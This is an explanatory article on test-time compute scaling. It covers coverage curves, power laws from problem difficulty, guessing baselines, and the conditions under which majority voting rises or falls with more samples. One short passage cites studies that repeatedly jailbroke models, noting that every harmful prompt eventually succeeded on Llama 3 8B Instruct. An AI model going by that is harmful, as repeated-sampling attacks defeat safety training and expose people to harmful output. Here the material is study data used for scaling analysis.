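# Whether accuracy keeps rising with inference budget, and how to measure accuracy against cost

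## What does it mean for accuracy to rise with inference budget, and for a budget to be optimal?

A large language model uses computation at two stages. Training uses an enormous amount once. Answering each question then uses a little more, because the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. The computation used to answer questions is called test-time compute, or inference compute. Users and developers can increase it by having the model write out longer reasoning, sampling many answers and keeping one, or letting the model work on a task for hours. The inference budget is the limit they set on this computation for a single problem, and they may measure it in samples, tokens, arithmetic operations, time or money. Test-time scaling means raising that budget to get more correct answers.

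The practice became prominent in September 2024 with o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, rising steadily as the model used more compute. Newer charts cover harder problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane that had been open since 1946. OpenAI (2026) then measured how often its models solved that problem at different levels of test-time compute.

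Benchmark scores now depend so heavily on inference budget that Noam Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* argues for replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly objects that a single score for an AI agent doesn't show how large a budget the agent was allowed. People often ask where the "sweet spot" on such a curve is, but they mean several different things by the term.

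### Four ways to spend the budget

A small example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The answer is 26. The textbook method starts with 100 and subtracts the number of multiples of 2, of 3 and of 5. It then adds back the number of multiples of 6, of 10 and of 15, which were subtracted more than once, and subtracts 3 for the multiples of all three (30, 60 and 90). Leaving out the last step gives 29.

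In **parallel sampling**, a program puts the same question to the model several times. The answers can differ because generation is partly random. Suppose the correct answer is 26 and five samples give 29, 29, 26, 29 and 31. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer, 29, which is wrong. Best-of-N has a scoring model rate each of the N answers and returns the highest-rated one, so it succeeds only if the scorer rates 26 above the rest.

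**Longer reasoning.** The model produces one answer but writes more before giving it. After reaching 29, it might try the same method on the numbers from 1 to 30 and get nine. If it then listed the qualifying numbers by hand, it would find only eight (1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29) and so discover the missing step.

In a **search over partial solutions**, the model proposes several first steps: list all hundred numbers, use the subtraction method, or notice that the pattern of divisibility repeats every 30. A scoring model rates these unfinished attempts, the program drops the weak ones, and the model extends the others. Here the repeating pattern gives the answer quickly, as 8 + 8 + 8 + 2. Beam search, a common version, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage. A larger budget allows more branches or deeper ones.

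**Longer agent trajectories.** With tools, the model can write a short program that tests every number, run it, read an error message, fix the bug, run it again and submit 26. The whole run, including the tool calls, is a trajectory. This is unnecessary for counting to a hundred, but it is the normal way to work on serious software or security tasks, where budgets are much larger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per trajectory in its main experiment.

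These categories overlap. In *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026) have a separate category for "multi-turn correction", in which a model revises its answer in response to feedback, but an agent does much the same when it reads an error message. They also stress that the methods can be combined, as o1's AIME results illustrate. The model averaged 74% with one long chain of reasoning per problem. It scored 83% with a vote among 64 such chains, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000.

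Two methods that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) therefore counts total tokens separately from sequential tokens. Total tokens track the overall compute, while sequential tokens, which the model has to produce one after another, set the minimum delay. Five parallel samples of 2,000 tokens each use 10,000 total tokens but only 2,000 sequential ones. A single chain of 10,000 tokens has the same total but takes about five times as long.

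### What exactly goes up

An accuracy curve plots accuracy against inference budget for one model, one method and one set of tasks. Changing any of these gives a different curve. For example, the 64-sample vote that added nine points to o1's score on AIME added less than one point, from 77.3% to 78.0%, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

What counts as a success also matters. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. In the counting example, one of the five samples was correct, so the problem counts as solved under this measure, even though the vote returned a wrong answer, 29, to the user. Coverage cannot fall as samples are added, because a new wrong answer doesn't remove an earlier correct one, and in practice it often keeps rising over a very large number of samples. The accuracy of the returned answer also depends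 on selection, the step that picks one answer from the samples.

Selection is easy with a good verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. A proof checker for formal mathematics is a nearly perfect verifier. Unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers write for their code, are useful but imperfect, because a faulty program can pass them and still fail on an untested case. For an ordinary word problem, the best available method may be a vote or a learned scorer.

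Coverage can rise much more than the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried several ways of selecting an answer, including majority voting and scoring models, but the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples were more useful when unit tests could identify correct solutions. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, another model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250.

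For agents there is a similar trap, and it sits in the formula. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit answers repeatedly during a trajectory. For pass-or-fail tasks, their curve for trajectory *i* is

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first correct submission came within } t \text{ tokens,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the accuracy curve is the average of these over all trajectories. A curve built this way never goes down. If the model submits a correct answer and then replaces it with a wrong one, the credit stays. The researchers checked how much this matters in the runs where the model got no feedback on its submissions. Scoring only the first or the last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, above all on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which models tended to reach a good answer and then spoil it.

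The best-method curve, which gives the highest accuracy that any available method reaches within each budget, cannot fall either, because someone with a larger budget can always leave part of it unused. Agarwal and colleagues describe this kind of curve when they conclude, from tests of eight open models on mathematics and science questions, that the best achievable performance "scales monotonically with compute budget". In the same experiments, beam search got worse or failed to improve as the beam widened, which is consistent with their conclusion because beam search is only one method. The conclusion therefore doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to a user who picks one method and keeps giving it more compute. It also doesn't establish the size of the gain, which could be ten points or a tenth of a point.

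### Reading a logarithmic cost axis

Suppose that a model gains ten points of accuracy every time its budget grows tenfold. With invented prices:

| Budget per problem | Accuracy | Extra cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 40% | – |
| $0.10 | 50% | $0.09 |
| $1 | 60% | $0.90 |
| $10 | 70% | $9 |

On an ordinary cost axis, these points rise steeply at the left edge and then seem to flatten. On a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten, they form a straight line. This pattern is called log-linear scaling, and many published results on test-time compute roughly fit it. It means that each equal gain in accuracy costs a constant multiple of the one before it, in this case ten times as much.

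Soon after o1 appeared, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a guide to such charts for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He notes that people are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in the usual chart of Moore's law, where a straight line means that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. The o1 chart instead has compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to keep rising at a steady rate. Ord called the underlying returns "disappointing" and pointed out that OpenAI had put no numbers on the compute axis.

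Ord compared the o1 chart with the coverage curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which come from brute force, or simply trying again. He found that these curves also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. They must eventually bend because no score can exceed 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the chart gave little evidence either way.

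His other example was o3, o1's successor, on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The o1 models scored up to 32% and o3 scored between 76% and 88%, but OpenAI had published no results for the two at the same cost. The high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for $3. Some of the improvement surely came from a better model, but nobody could work out how much from the published results.

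Calling log-linear returns "disappointing" may be too strong in general. Equal distances on a logarithmic cost axis represent equal ratios, and a tenfold increase from a hundredth of a cent is nothing to worry about, while one from $3,000 usually is. Whether log-linear returns are bad news therefore depends on the actual dollar amounts, so the missing numbers on OpenAI's axis are a more serious fault than the choice of scale.

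Ord's advice on what progress should look like holds up better. If a new model's curve is the old one shifted to the left, the new model reaches the same accuracy at a constant fraction of the old cost. Where the curve is straight, this is equivalent to an upward shift. In the table above, a model ten times cheaper would score ten points more at every budget. Ord thought this respectable but not dramatic. He would be more impressed by a steeper slope, which means that each further gain requires a smaller multiple of the budget, or by a higher ceiling, which means that the new model can solve problems the old one would not have solved at any affordable price.

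### Peak, plateau and best value

People use "sweet spot" for at least three different budgets.

An optimal budget can mean the budget at which accuracy peaks. Beyond it, more compute makes the answers worse, so a user should stop there even if compute is free. For example, when Agarwal and colleagues ran beam search on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam held more than two partial solutions. Coverage and the best-method curve, however, can never decline as the budget grows.

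People also mean the budget at which the curve flattens, the start of the plateau. This one needs a threshold, since "flat" has no natural definition. McFadyen and colleagues speak of weak remaining growth when accuracy is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate that rate from the last doubling before the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

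where *y* is accuracy in percentage points. The choice of yardstick has odd effects. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, raising the budget from about 7.3 million tokens to 10 million added only 1.3 points, and the researchers describe the remaining headroom as small. Yet all six models there count as still growing. There is no contradiction: 1.3 points from a budget increase of about 37% works out at roughly nine points per tenfold increase. Someone paying by the token sees a plateau, and someone looking at a logarithmic chart sees a slope.

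Unsurprisingly, reports of plateaus differ. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models of every release period it covers. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of hacking exercises. Whether a plateau appears depends as much on the tasks and the range of budgets as on the models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in a review of capability metrics (2026) that the score at the plateau is undefined if a curve's slope never drops below the chosen value.

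In the remaining sense, the optimal budget is the one that offers the best value, or the cost-optimal budget. It depends on both the accuracy curve and what a correct answer is worth. METR expresses this with a utility function *U*(*s*, *x*), which assigns a value to getting score *s* for expenditure *x*. The cost-optimal budget is the *x* that maximises *U*(*s*(*x*), *x*), where *s*(*x*) is the accuracy curve.

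An accuracy curve can have a best-value budget even if it has no peak, as the invented prices in the table above show. If a correct answer is worth $5, ten more points of accuracy are worth 50 cents on average. Raising the budget from 1 cent to 10 cents adds ten points for 9 cents, which is worthwhile, but raising it again to $1 adds the next ten for 90 cents, which is a loss. Ten cents is therefore the best of the four budgets, although accuracy keeps rising all the way down the table and shows no plateau by the one-point rule. If a correct answer is worth $50, the best of the four is $1.

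That sum treats every ten points as equally valuable, which is often false. METR gives the example that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, because a system that never fails can work without someone checking it. A buyer who needs those last five points may sensibly pay for a budget that would be wasteful for a buyer who doesn't, even with the same model and tasks.

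## Why does repeated sampling keep finding more correct answers?

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$c(n) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by $1-p$, which is at most 1, so $c(n)$ cannot go down. Coverage on a benchmark is the average of $c(n)$ over its problems, so it cannot go down either. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ samples adds the average of $p(1-p)^n$ to coverage, and this gain shrinks as $n$ grows.

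If a single sample has any chance $p > 0$ of being correct, the chance that all $n$ samples fail, $(1-p)^n$, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the model eventually solves the problem. Coverage therefore approaches $1-\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of problems with $p = 0$, which the model never solves however many samples it draws. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this formally in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

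This limit is of little practical use, and what matters in practice is how fast coverage rises. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible string of tokens some chance of appearing would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. A monkey typing at random would too, which is where the title *Large Language Monkeys* comes from. It is also hard to tell by experiment whether a problem is hopeless or just very hard. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no success.

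The independence assumption is reasonable when a program sends the same prompt anew for each sample, but it fails when the model sees its earlier attempts and tries to improve on them. Bay and Yearick tested the assumption on 500 MATH problems, using a small Llama model and five sessions of 256 samples per problem. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions only slightly more than chance would produce, with an estimated correlation of about 0.0007.

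### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues made the best-known measurements of coverage in 2024. Besides MATH and SWE-bench Lite, they used 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 140 competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and 130 statements from MiniF2F-MATH. The model had to prove the MiniF2F-MATH statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They drew 10,000 samples per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a whole agent trajectory and they drew 250. Their models ranged from 70 million parameters to more than 70 billion.

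The rise from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite took a fairly weak model past the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Some of the smallest models improved by larger factors. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. However, all eight Pythia models had zero coverage on CodeContests after 10,000 samples. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. In the formula, $p$ was either zero or too small to detect.

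Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than sampling an expensive one once. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The models and prices are long out of date, but the comparison shows why people became interested in repeated sampling.

A researcher doesn't need a new experiment for every point on the curve. If $N$ samples of a problem include $C$ correct ones, an unbiased estimate of coverage with $k$ samples is

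$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. In the counting problem above, one of the five samples was correct, so 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain no correct sample, and the estimate for two samples is 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

Brown and colleagues then looked for a simple formula that would fit the measured curves. They chose an exponentiated power law,

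$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

with $a$ and $b$ both negative, so that $-\log c$ falls as a power of $k$. When coverage is close to 1, $-\log c$ is almost the same as the miss rate $1-c$, the share of problems still unsolved. The formula then means that each tenfold increase in samples divides the miss rate by the same factor.

Many curves fitted the formula well, but some didn't. The worst fits were on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departs from it. The researchers described their laws as less exact than training scaling laws, and they had no explanation for why a power law should appear.

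### An exponential for each problem, a power law for the benchmark

The power law is odd because $(1-p)^n$ is an exponential and falls much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the data and found that each problem followed an exponential, while the average over problems followed a power law.

Repeated sampling keeps finding more correct answers because problems differ in difficulty. The easy ones are solved within a few samples. After $n$ samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a per-sample success rate below about $1/n$, so the fraction still unsolved depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

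The Beta distribution makes this precise. It is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If success rates follow it, their density is

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. When $\alpha$ is below 1, problems pile up near $p=0$. The miss rate is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over this density:

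$$M(n)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+n-1}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The factor $(1-p)^n$ merely turns $\beta$ into $\beta+n$, so the integral is another Beta constant. Beta constants can be written with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial to fractions: $B(x,y)=\Gamma(x)\Gamma(y)/\Gamma(x+y)$. After cancelling, the only part of $M(n)$ that still depends on $n$ is the ratio $\Gamma(n+\beta)/\Gamma(n+\beta+\alpha)$, which is close to $n^{-\alpha}$ when $n$ is large. So

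$$M(n)\approx C\,n^{-\alpha},\qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

The miss rate falls as a power of $n$, and the exponent depends only on $\alpha$, which describes the hard end of the benchmark.

The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks on which a single sample succeeds 23% of the time on average. Every problem on the first has that success rate, while success rates on the second vary across problems according to a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=1$.

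| Samples per problem | Unsolved, equal difficulty | Unsolved, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 4 in a trillion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 5.7% |

Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage when there are two or more samples.

Halving the failure rate also takes very different numbers of samples in the two cases. On a single problem with $p=0.3$, two more samples roughly halve the chance of total failure no matter how many came before, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With a power law, each halving multiplies the number of samples by $2^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0.3$ that is about ten, so if the last halving took the budget from 10 samples to 100, the next one takes it to 1,000.

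A small $\alpha$ also produces the log-linear curves described earlier. While $\alpha\ln n$ is small, $n^{-\alpha}=e^{-\alpha\ln n}$ is close to $1-\alpha\ln n$, so coverage gains about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in $n$. The gains must shrink as $n$ grows, and in the table the tenfold steps add 33, 22, 11 and 6 points.

The power law can't last forever on a real benchmark, because the number of problems is finite. Eventually only a few remain unsolved, and the miss rate goes back to falling exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest solvable problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.44% on MATH, which is 126 of 128 problems. Beyond that point, the curve depends on just two problems, so we can't infer much from its shape.

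### Difficulty, memory and forecasting

The Beta distribution is convenient but not essential. Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that $-\log$ of coverage follows a power law with exponent $b$ if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, so the rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) similarly finds that the noisiest test cases dominate the failures in a linear model simple enough to solve by hand.

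The theorem also explains an exception found by earlier researchers, who repeatedly tried to jailbreak several models (get around their safety training). For most models, the average failure rate of these attempts followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct it fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every harmful prompt worked on that model within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline.

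It is less clear why real benchmarks have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If the second conjecture is right, the next benchmark may well not follow a power law.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached the same kind of curve a few months earlier by assuming that the system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. He draws each problem's failure probability from a Beta distribution and adds a ceiling to account for problems the system never solves. His $\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha$ above because his distribution describes failures instead of successes. Fitting his model to the curves from Brown and colleagues gives values of $\beta$ around 0.35, so halving the miss rate takes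 about seven times as many samples.

That derivation barely depends on the memorisation explanation, since any other reason for success rates to vary would lead to the same algebra. Levi notes that many models would give the same form, and he regards this as a strength.

His second derivation is a real alternative. Here the problems need not differ in difficulty, but the attempts are correlated, so that $k$ attempts are worth only

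$$k_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} i^{-\kappa}$$

independent ones, where a larger $\kappa$ means that later attempts add less. If this were the main cause, progress would slow down on each individual problem as well as on average. Levi found correlations of this kind in a small image-generating network that he trained to reproduce 400 pictures of clothing. For language models, the evidence favours differences in difficulty. Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently, the curves for single problems are exponential, and Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts.

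Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also start from differences in difficulty, but focus on prediction. The usual method is to take a modest number of samples, plot $-\log$ of coverage against the number of samples on two logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line. They found that this works badly, and that the line sometimes predicts coverage above 100%. The points on the plot all come from the same samples, so they are not independent measurements, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may not hold on some datasets, and where it does, it usually appears only at large $k$, so a line through the early points can have the wrong slope.

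Their own method fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. It also takes each new sample from the problem with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems provide almost no information about large budgets. On mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, the method's predictions were the closest to the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per problem. The approach of Schaeffer and colleagues, which groups success rates into bins before fitting, consistently underestimated coverage at large $k$. A fitted distribution can also help a buyer decide when to stop sampling.

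These forecasts are limited because the data can't resolve success rates below about 1 in 10,000, which are the ones that matter for budgets of a million samples. Real success rates also may not follow a Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues add that developers with far more data might do better with a plain power law.

Two models can rank differently with one sample than with many, because accuracy at large budgets depends mainly on the hardest problems. For example, one model might solve every problem 30% of the time, while another solves half the problems 80% of the time and the rest never. The second model is more accurate with one sample, 40% to 30%, but the first is more accurate with ten, 97% to 50%. Further training can cause such a reversal, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, recommends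 reporting the whole curve from 1 to 256 samples. On four mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the method in *INFUSER* (2026) kept its lead over the original model at every budget up to 128 samples. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the two models' curves crossed at four samples because the trained model's answers had become more consistent but less varied.

### Lucky guesses

A program that guesses at random among four options, without reading the question, has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt. With ten attempts per question, its coverage is 94%. *INFUSER* therefore leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its coverage curves.

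Guessing can also work on questions without listed options. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich et al., 2025) tested a method that guessed the most common answers in the MATH training set, in order of frequency, without looking at the problems. The first 1,000 guesses included the correct answer to 73% of the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues used. Every Pythia model did worse than this list. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% looks much less impressive given that the list did better with a tenth as many attempts and no model.

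Stronger models did beat the list. With 1,000 samples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems. But ten samples followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%, so most of the model's advantage came from its first few samples. Yona and colleagues propose to measure coverage relative to guessing:

$$\frac{\text{coverage of the model}-\text{coverage of guessing}}{1-\text{coverage of guessing}}.$$

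For Llama-3-70B-Instruct this gives (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. For the Pythia models it is negative.

The list is hard to beat because it never repeats an answer, as a model often does. A model that loses to it may still sometimes reason correctly, so Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model derived 10 = 4*x* and concluded that *x* = 5, which happened to be the correct answer. Brown and colleagues had earlier checked 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in 96. The two results are compatible, since the Llama model is much stronger and its problems came from the easier GSM8K.

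That check also found a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer in the answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so it fell short of full coverage. The weaker 8B model did give it, so the problem counted as solved for that model.

Guessing is less of a worry for formal proofs and computer programs, where a correct output can run to many lines and there is no short list of common answers to try.

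Coverage favours lucky hits even without a small set of possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) introduces a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the model is right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, and shows that coverage is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

At $k=100$, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%. Coverage with 100 samples therefore barely distinguishes a model that is right one time in twenty from a model that is always right. This may not matter if a reliable checker will pick out the correct sample, but it matters a great deal for a user who will see only one answer.

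A more direct remedy is to count a sample only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. The metric CoT-Pass@K, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), does this, but it needs a language model to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in solutions. With two of the judge models, the score collapsed when the final answer was wrong, then rose again when the same wrong answer appeared consistently throughout the reasoning. The judges mainly checked whether the steps agreed with the answer and didn't reliably detect errors in the steps themselves.

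## Why can majority voting stop improving or get worse with more samples?

Coverage keeps rising with more samples because it requires only one correct sample. A majority vote returns the correct answer only if that answer is more common than every other answer, and drawing more samples doesn't make it more common. It only gives a more reliable estimate of which answer the model produces most often.

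In the counting problem above, suppose the model leaves out the last step on 60% of its attempts and gets 29, and finishes the method on the other 40% and gets 26. A single sample is right 40% of the time. A majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three samples and about 2% of the time with 101. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, is already above 99% with ten samples.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that voting works if the model is right more than half the time, or if its correct answers agree while its wrong answers scatter. Some problems meet neither condition, so more samples may not help on them. People often describe voting as if more samples always helped, and the guide itself says that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", with diminishing returns after about 40 samples. Its example is PaLM-540B, an old Google model, which went from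 56.5% on GSM8K with one chain of reasoning to 74.4% with a vote among 40.

Bay and Yearick state the general result. As samples accumulate, the share of samples giving each answer settles at the probability with which the model gives that answer, by the law of large numbers. The vote therefore settles on the most probable answer, which statisticians call the mode. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy approaches

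$$\pi_{\text{mode}} = \text{the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct}.$$

This number doesn't depend on the budget. If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong but the correct answer has some chance of appearing, more samples push coverage towards 100% and voting accuracy towards zero.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Consider a benchmark of questions with two possible answers. The model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

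| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 19.9% | 59.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy is highest with five votes, and slightly lower with 17 than with one. Bay and Yearick call $\pi_{\text{mode}}$ the "modal ceiling", but the name is a little misleading, because accuracy can approach $\pi_{\text{mode}}$ from above or below as the number of votes grows. Here $\pi_{\text{mode}}$ is 50%, and accuracy is higher than that for every finite number of votes in the table.

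### Finding the peak

The peak comes from comparing an odd number of votes, $K$, with $K+2$. Let $m=(K+1)/2$, the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. Two more votes can change the result only if the first $K$ were split $m$ to $m-1$. If the correct answer was one vote behind, it wins when both new votes are correct, and this whole sequence of events has probability

$$\binom{K}{m}p^{m-1}(1-p)^{m}\cdot p^2 .$$

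If it was one vote ahead, it loses when both new votes are wrong, which has probability

$$\binom{K}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{m-1}\cdot (1-p)^2 .$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta_K(p)=\binom{K}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m}\,(2p-1).$$

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives a short proof in which the factor $2p-1$ determines whether extra votes help or hurt. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how long they continue to do so. It is largest when $p$ is one half, so close contests take the most votes to settle.

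In the example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 on the easier half and 0.24 on the harder half. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 9.6 points on the easier half and lowers it by 4.8 on the harder half, so the ratio of gain to loss is 2. Each later step divides that ratio by 0.24/0.16, or 1.5. The ratio is 1.33 for the step from three votes to five and 0.89 for the step from five to seven. At that step the loss exceeds the gain, so accuracy peaks at five votes.

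The best-known analysis of this effect is by Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* They considered a benchmark where a share $\alpha$ of the questions has success rate $p_1$, above one half, and the rest have success rate $p_2$, below one half. By the formula above, two more votes raise accuracy when

$$\alpha(2p_1-1)[p_1(1-p_1)]^m > (1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)[p_2(1-p_2)]^m .$$

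A rise followed by a fall requires two things. The losses on hard questions must fade more slowly than the gains on easy ones, which happens when $p_2$ is closer to one half than $p_1$ is, or equivalently when $p_1+p_2>1$. The first step, at $m=1$, must also be a gain. Rearranging the inequality at $m=1$ gives

$$\alpha > 1-\frac1t,\qquad t=1+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)(1-2p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)(2p_1-1)}.$$

If $p_1+p_2>1$ but $\alpha$ is at or below this threshold, voting never helps. If $p_1+p_2<1$, accuracy keeps rising with more samples when $\alpha$ is at or above the threshold. When $\alpha$ is below the threshold, accuracy falls and then rises.

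The theorem as printed by Chen and colleagues reverses the inequality, giving $\alpha<1-1/t$ as the condition for a rise followed by a fall. The version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, has the same error. The error comes from a proof step that treats $p_1(1-p_1)$ as larger than $p_2(1-p_2)$ when $p_1+p_2>1$, although it is smaller.

The worked example matches the corrected version. Its $t$ is 1.5, so the threshold is one third. With half the questions easy, accuracy rises and then falls. If only 30% were easy, accuracy would drop immediately, from 52.0% with one vote to 51.5% with three. The researchers' simulations also match it. With success rates of 0.85 and 0.4, the threshold is about 0.35, and accuracy rose and then fell with easy shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

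Their formula for the best number of votes is correct:

$$K^*=\frac{2\,\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

For the worked example, this gives 2 log 3 / log 1.5, or about 5.4, and the nearest odd number is 5. The best number of votes can be very sensitive to the mix of questions. With success rates of 0.65 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, it is 1 when 40% of the questions are easy, 15 when 50% are, and about 30 when 60% are. A vote count tuned on one set of questions may therefore be a poor choice for a slightly different set.

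Real benchmarks have more than two levels of difficulty, which allows more complicated curves. Liu constructed five populations of two-answer questions on which a single vote is right exactly 75% of the time:

| Questions in the population | Effect of more votes | Accuracy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | None | 75% |
| Two thirds always right, one third right 25% of the time | Falls quickly | 66.7% |
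| 70% right 90% of the time, 30% right 40% of the time | Rises until five votes, then falls | 70% |
| 58% always right, 21% right 60% of the time, 21% right 20% of the time | Falls until five votes, then rises | 79.2% |
| 49% always right, 51% right 51% of the time | Rises very slowly | 100% |

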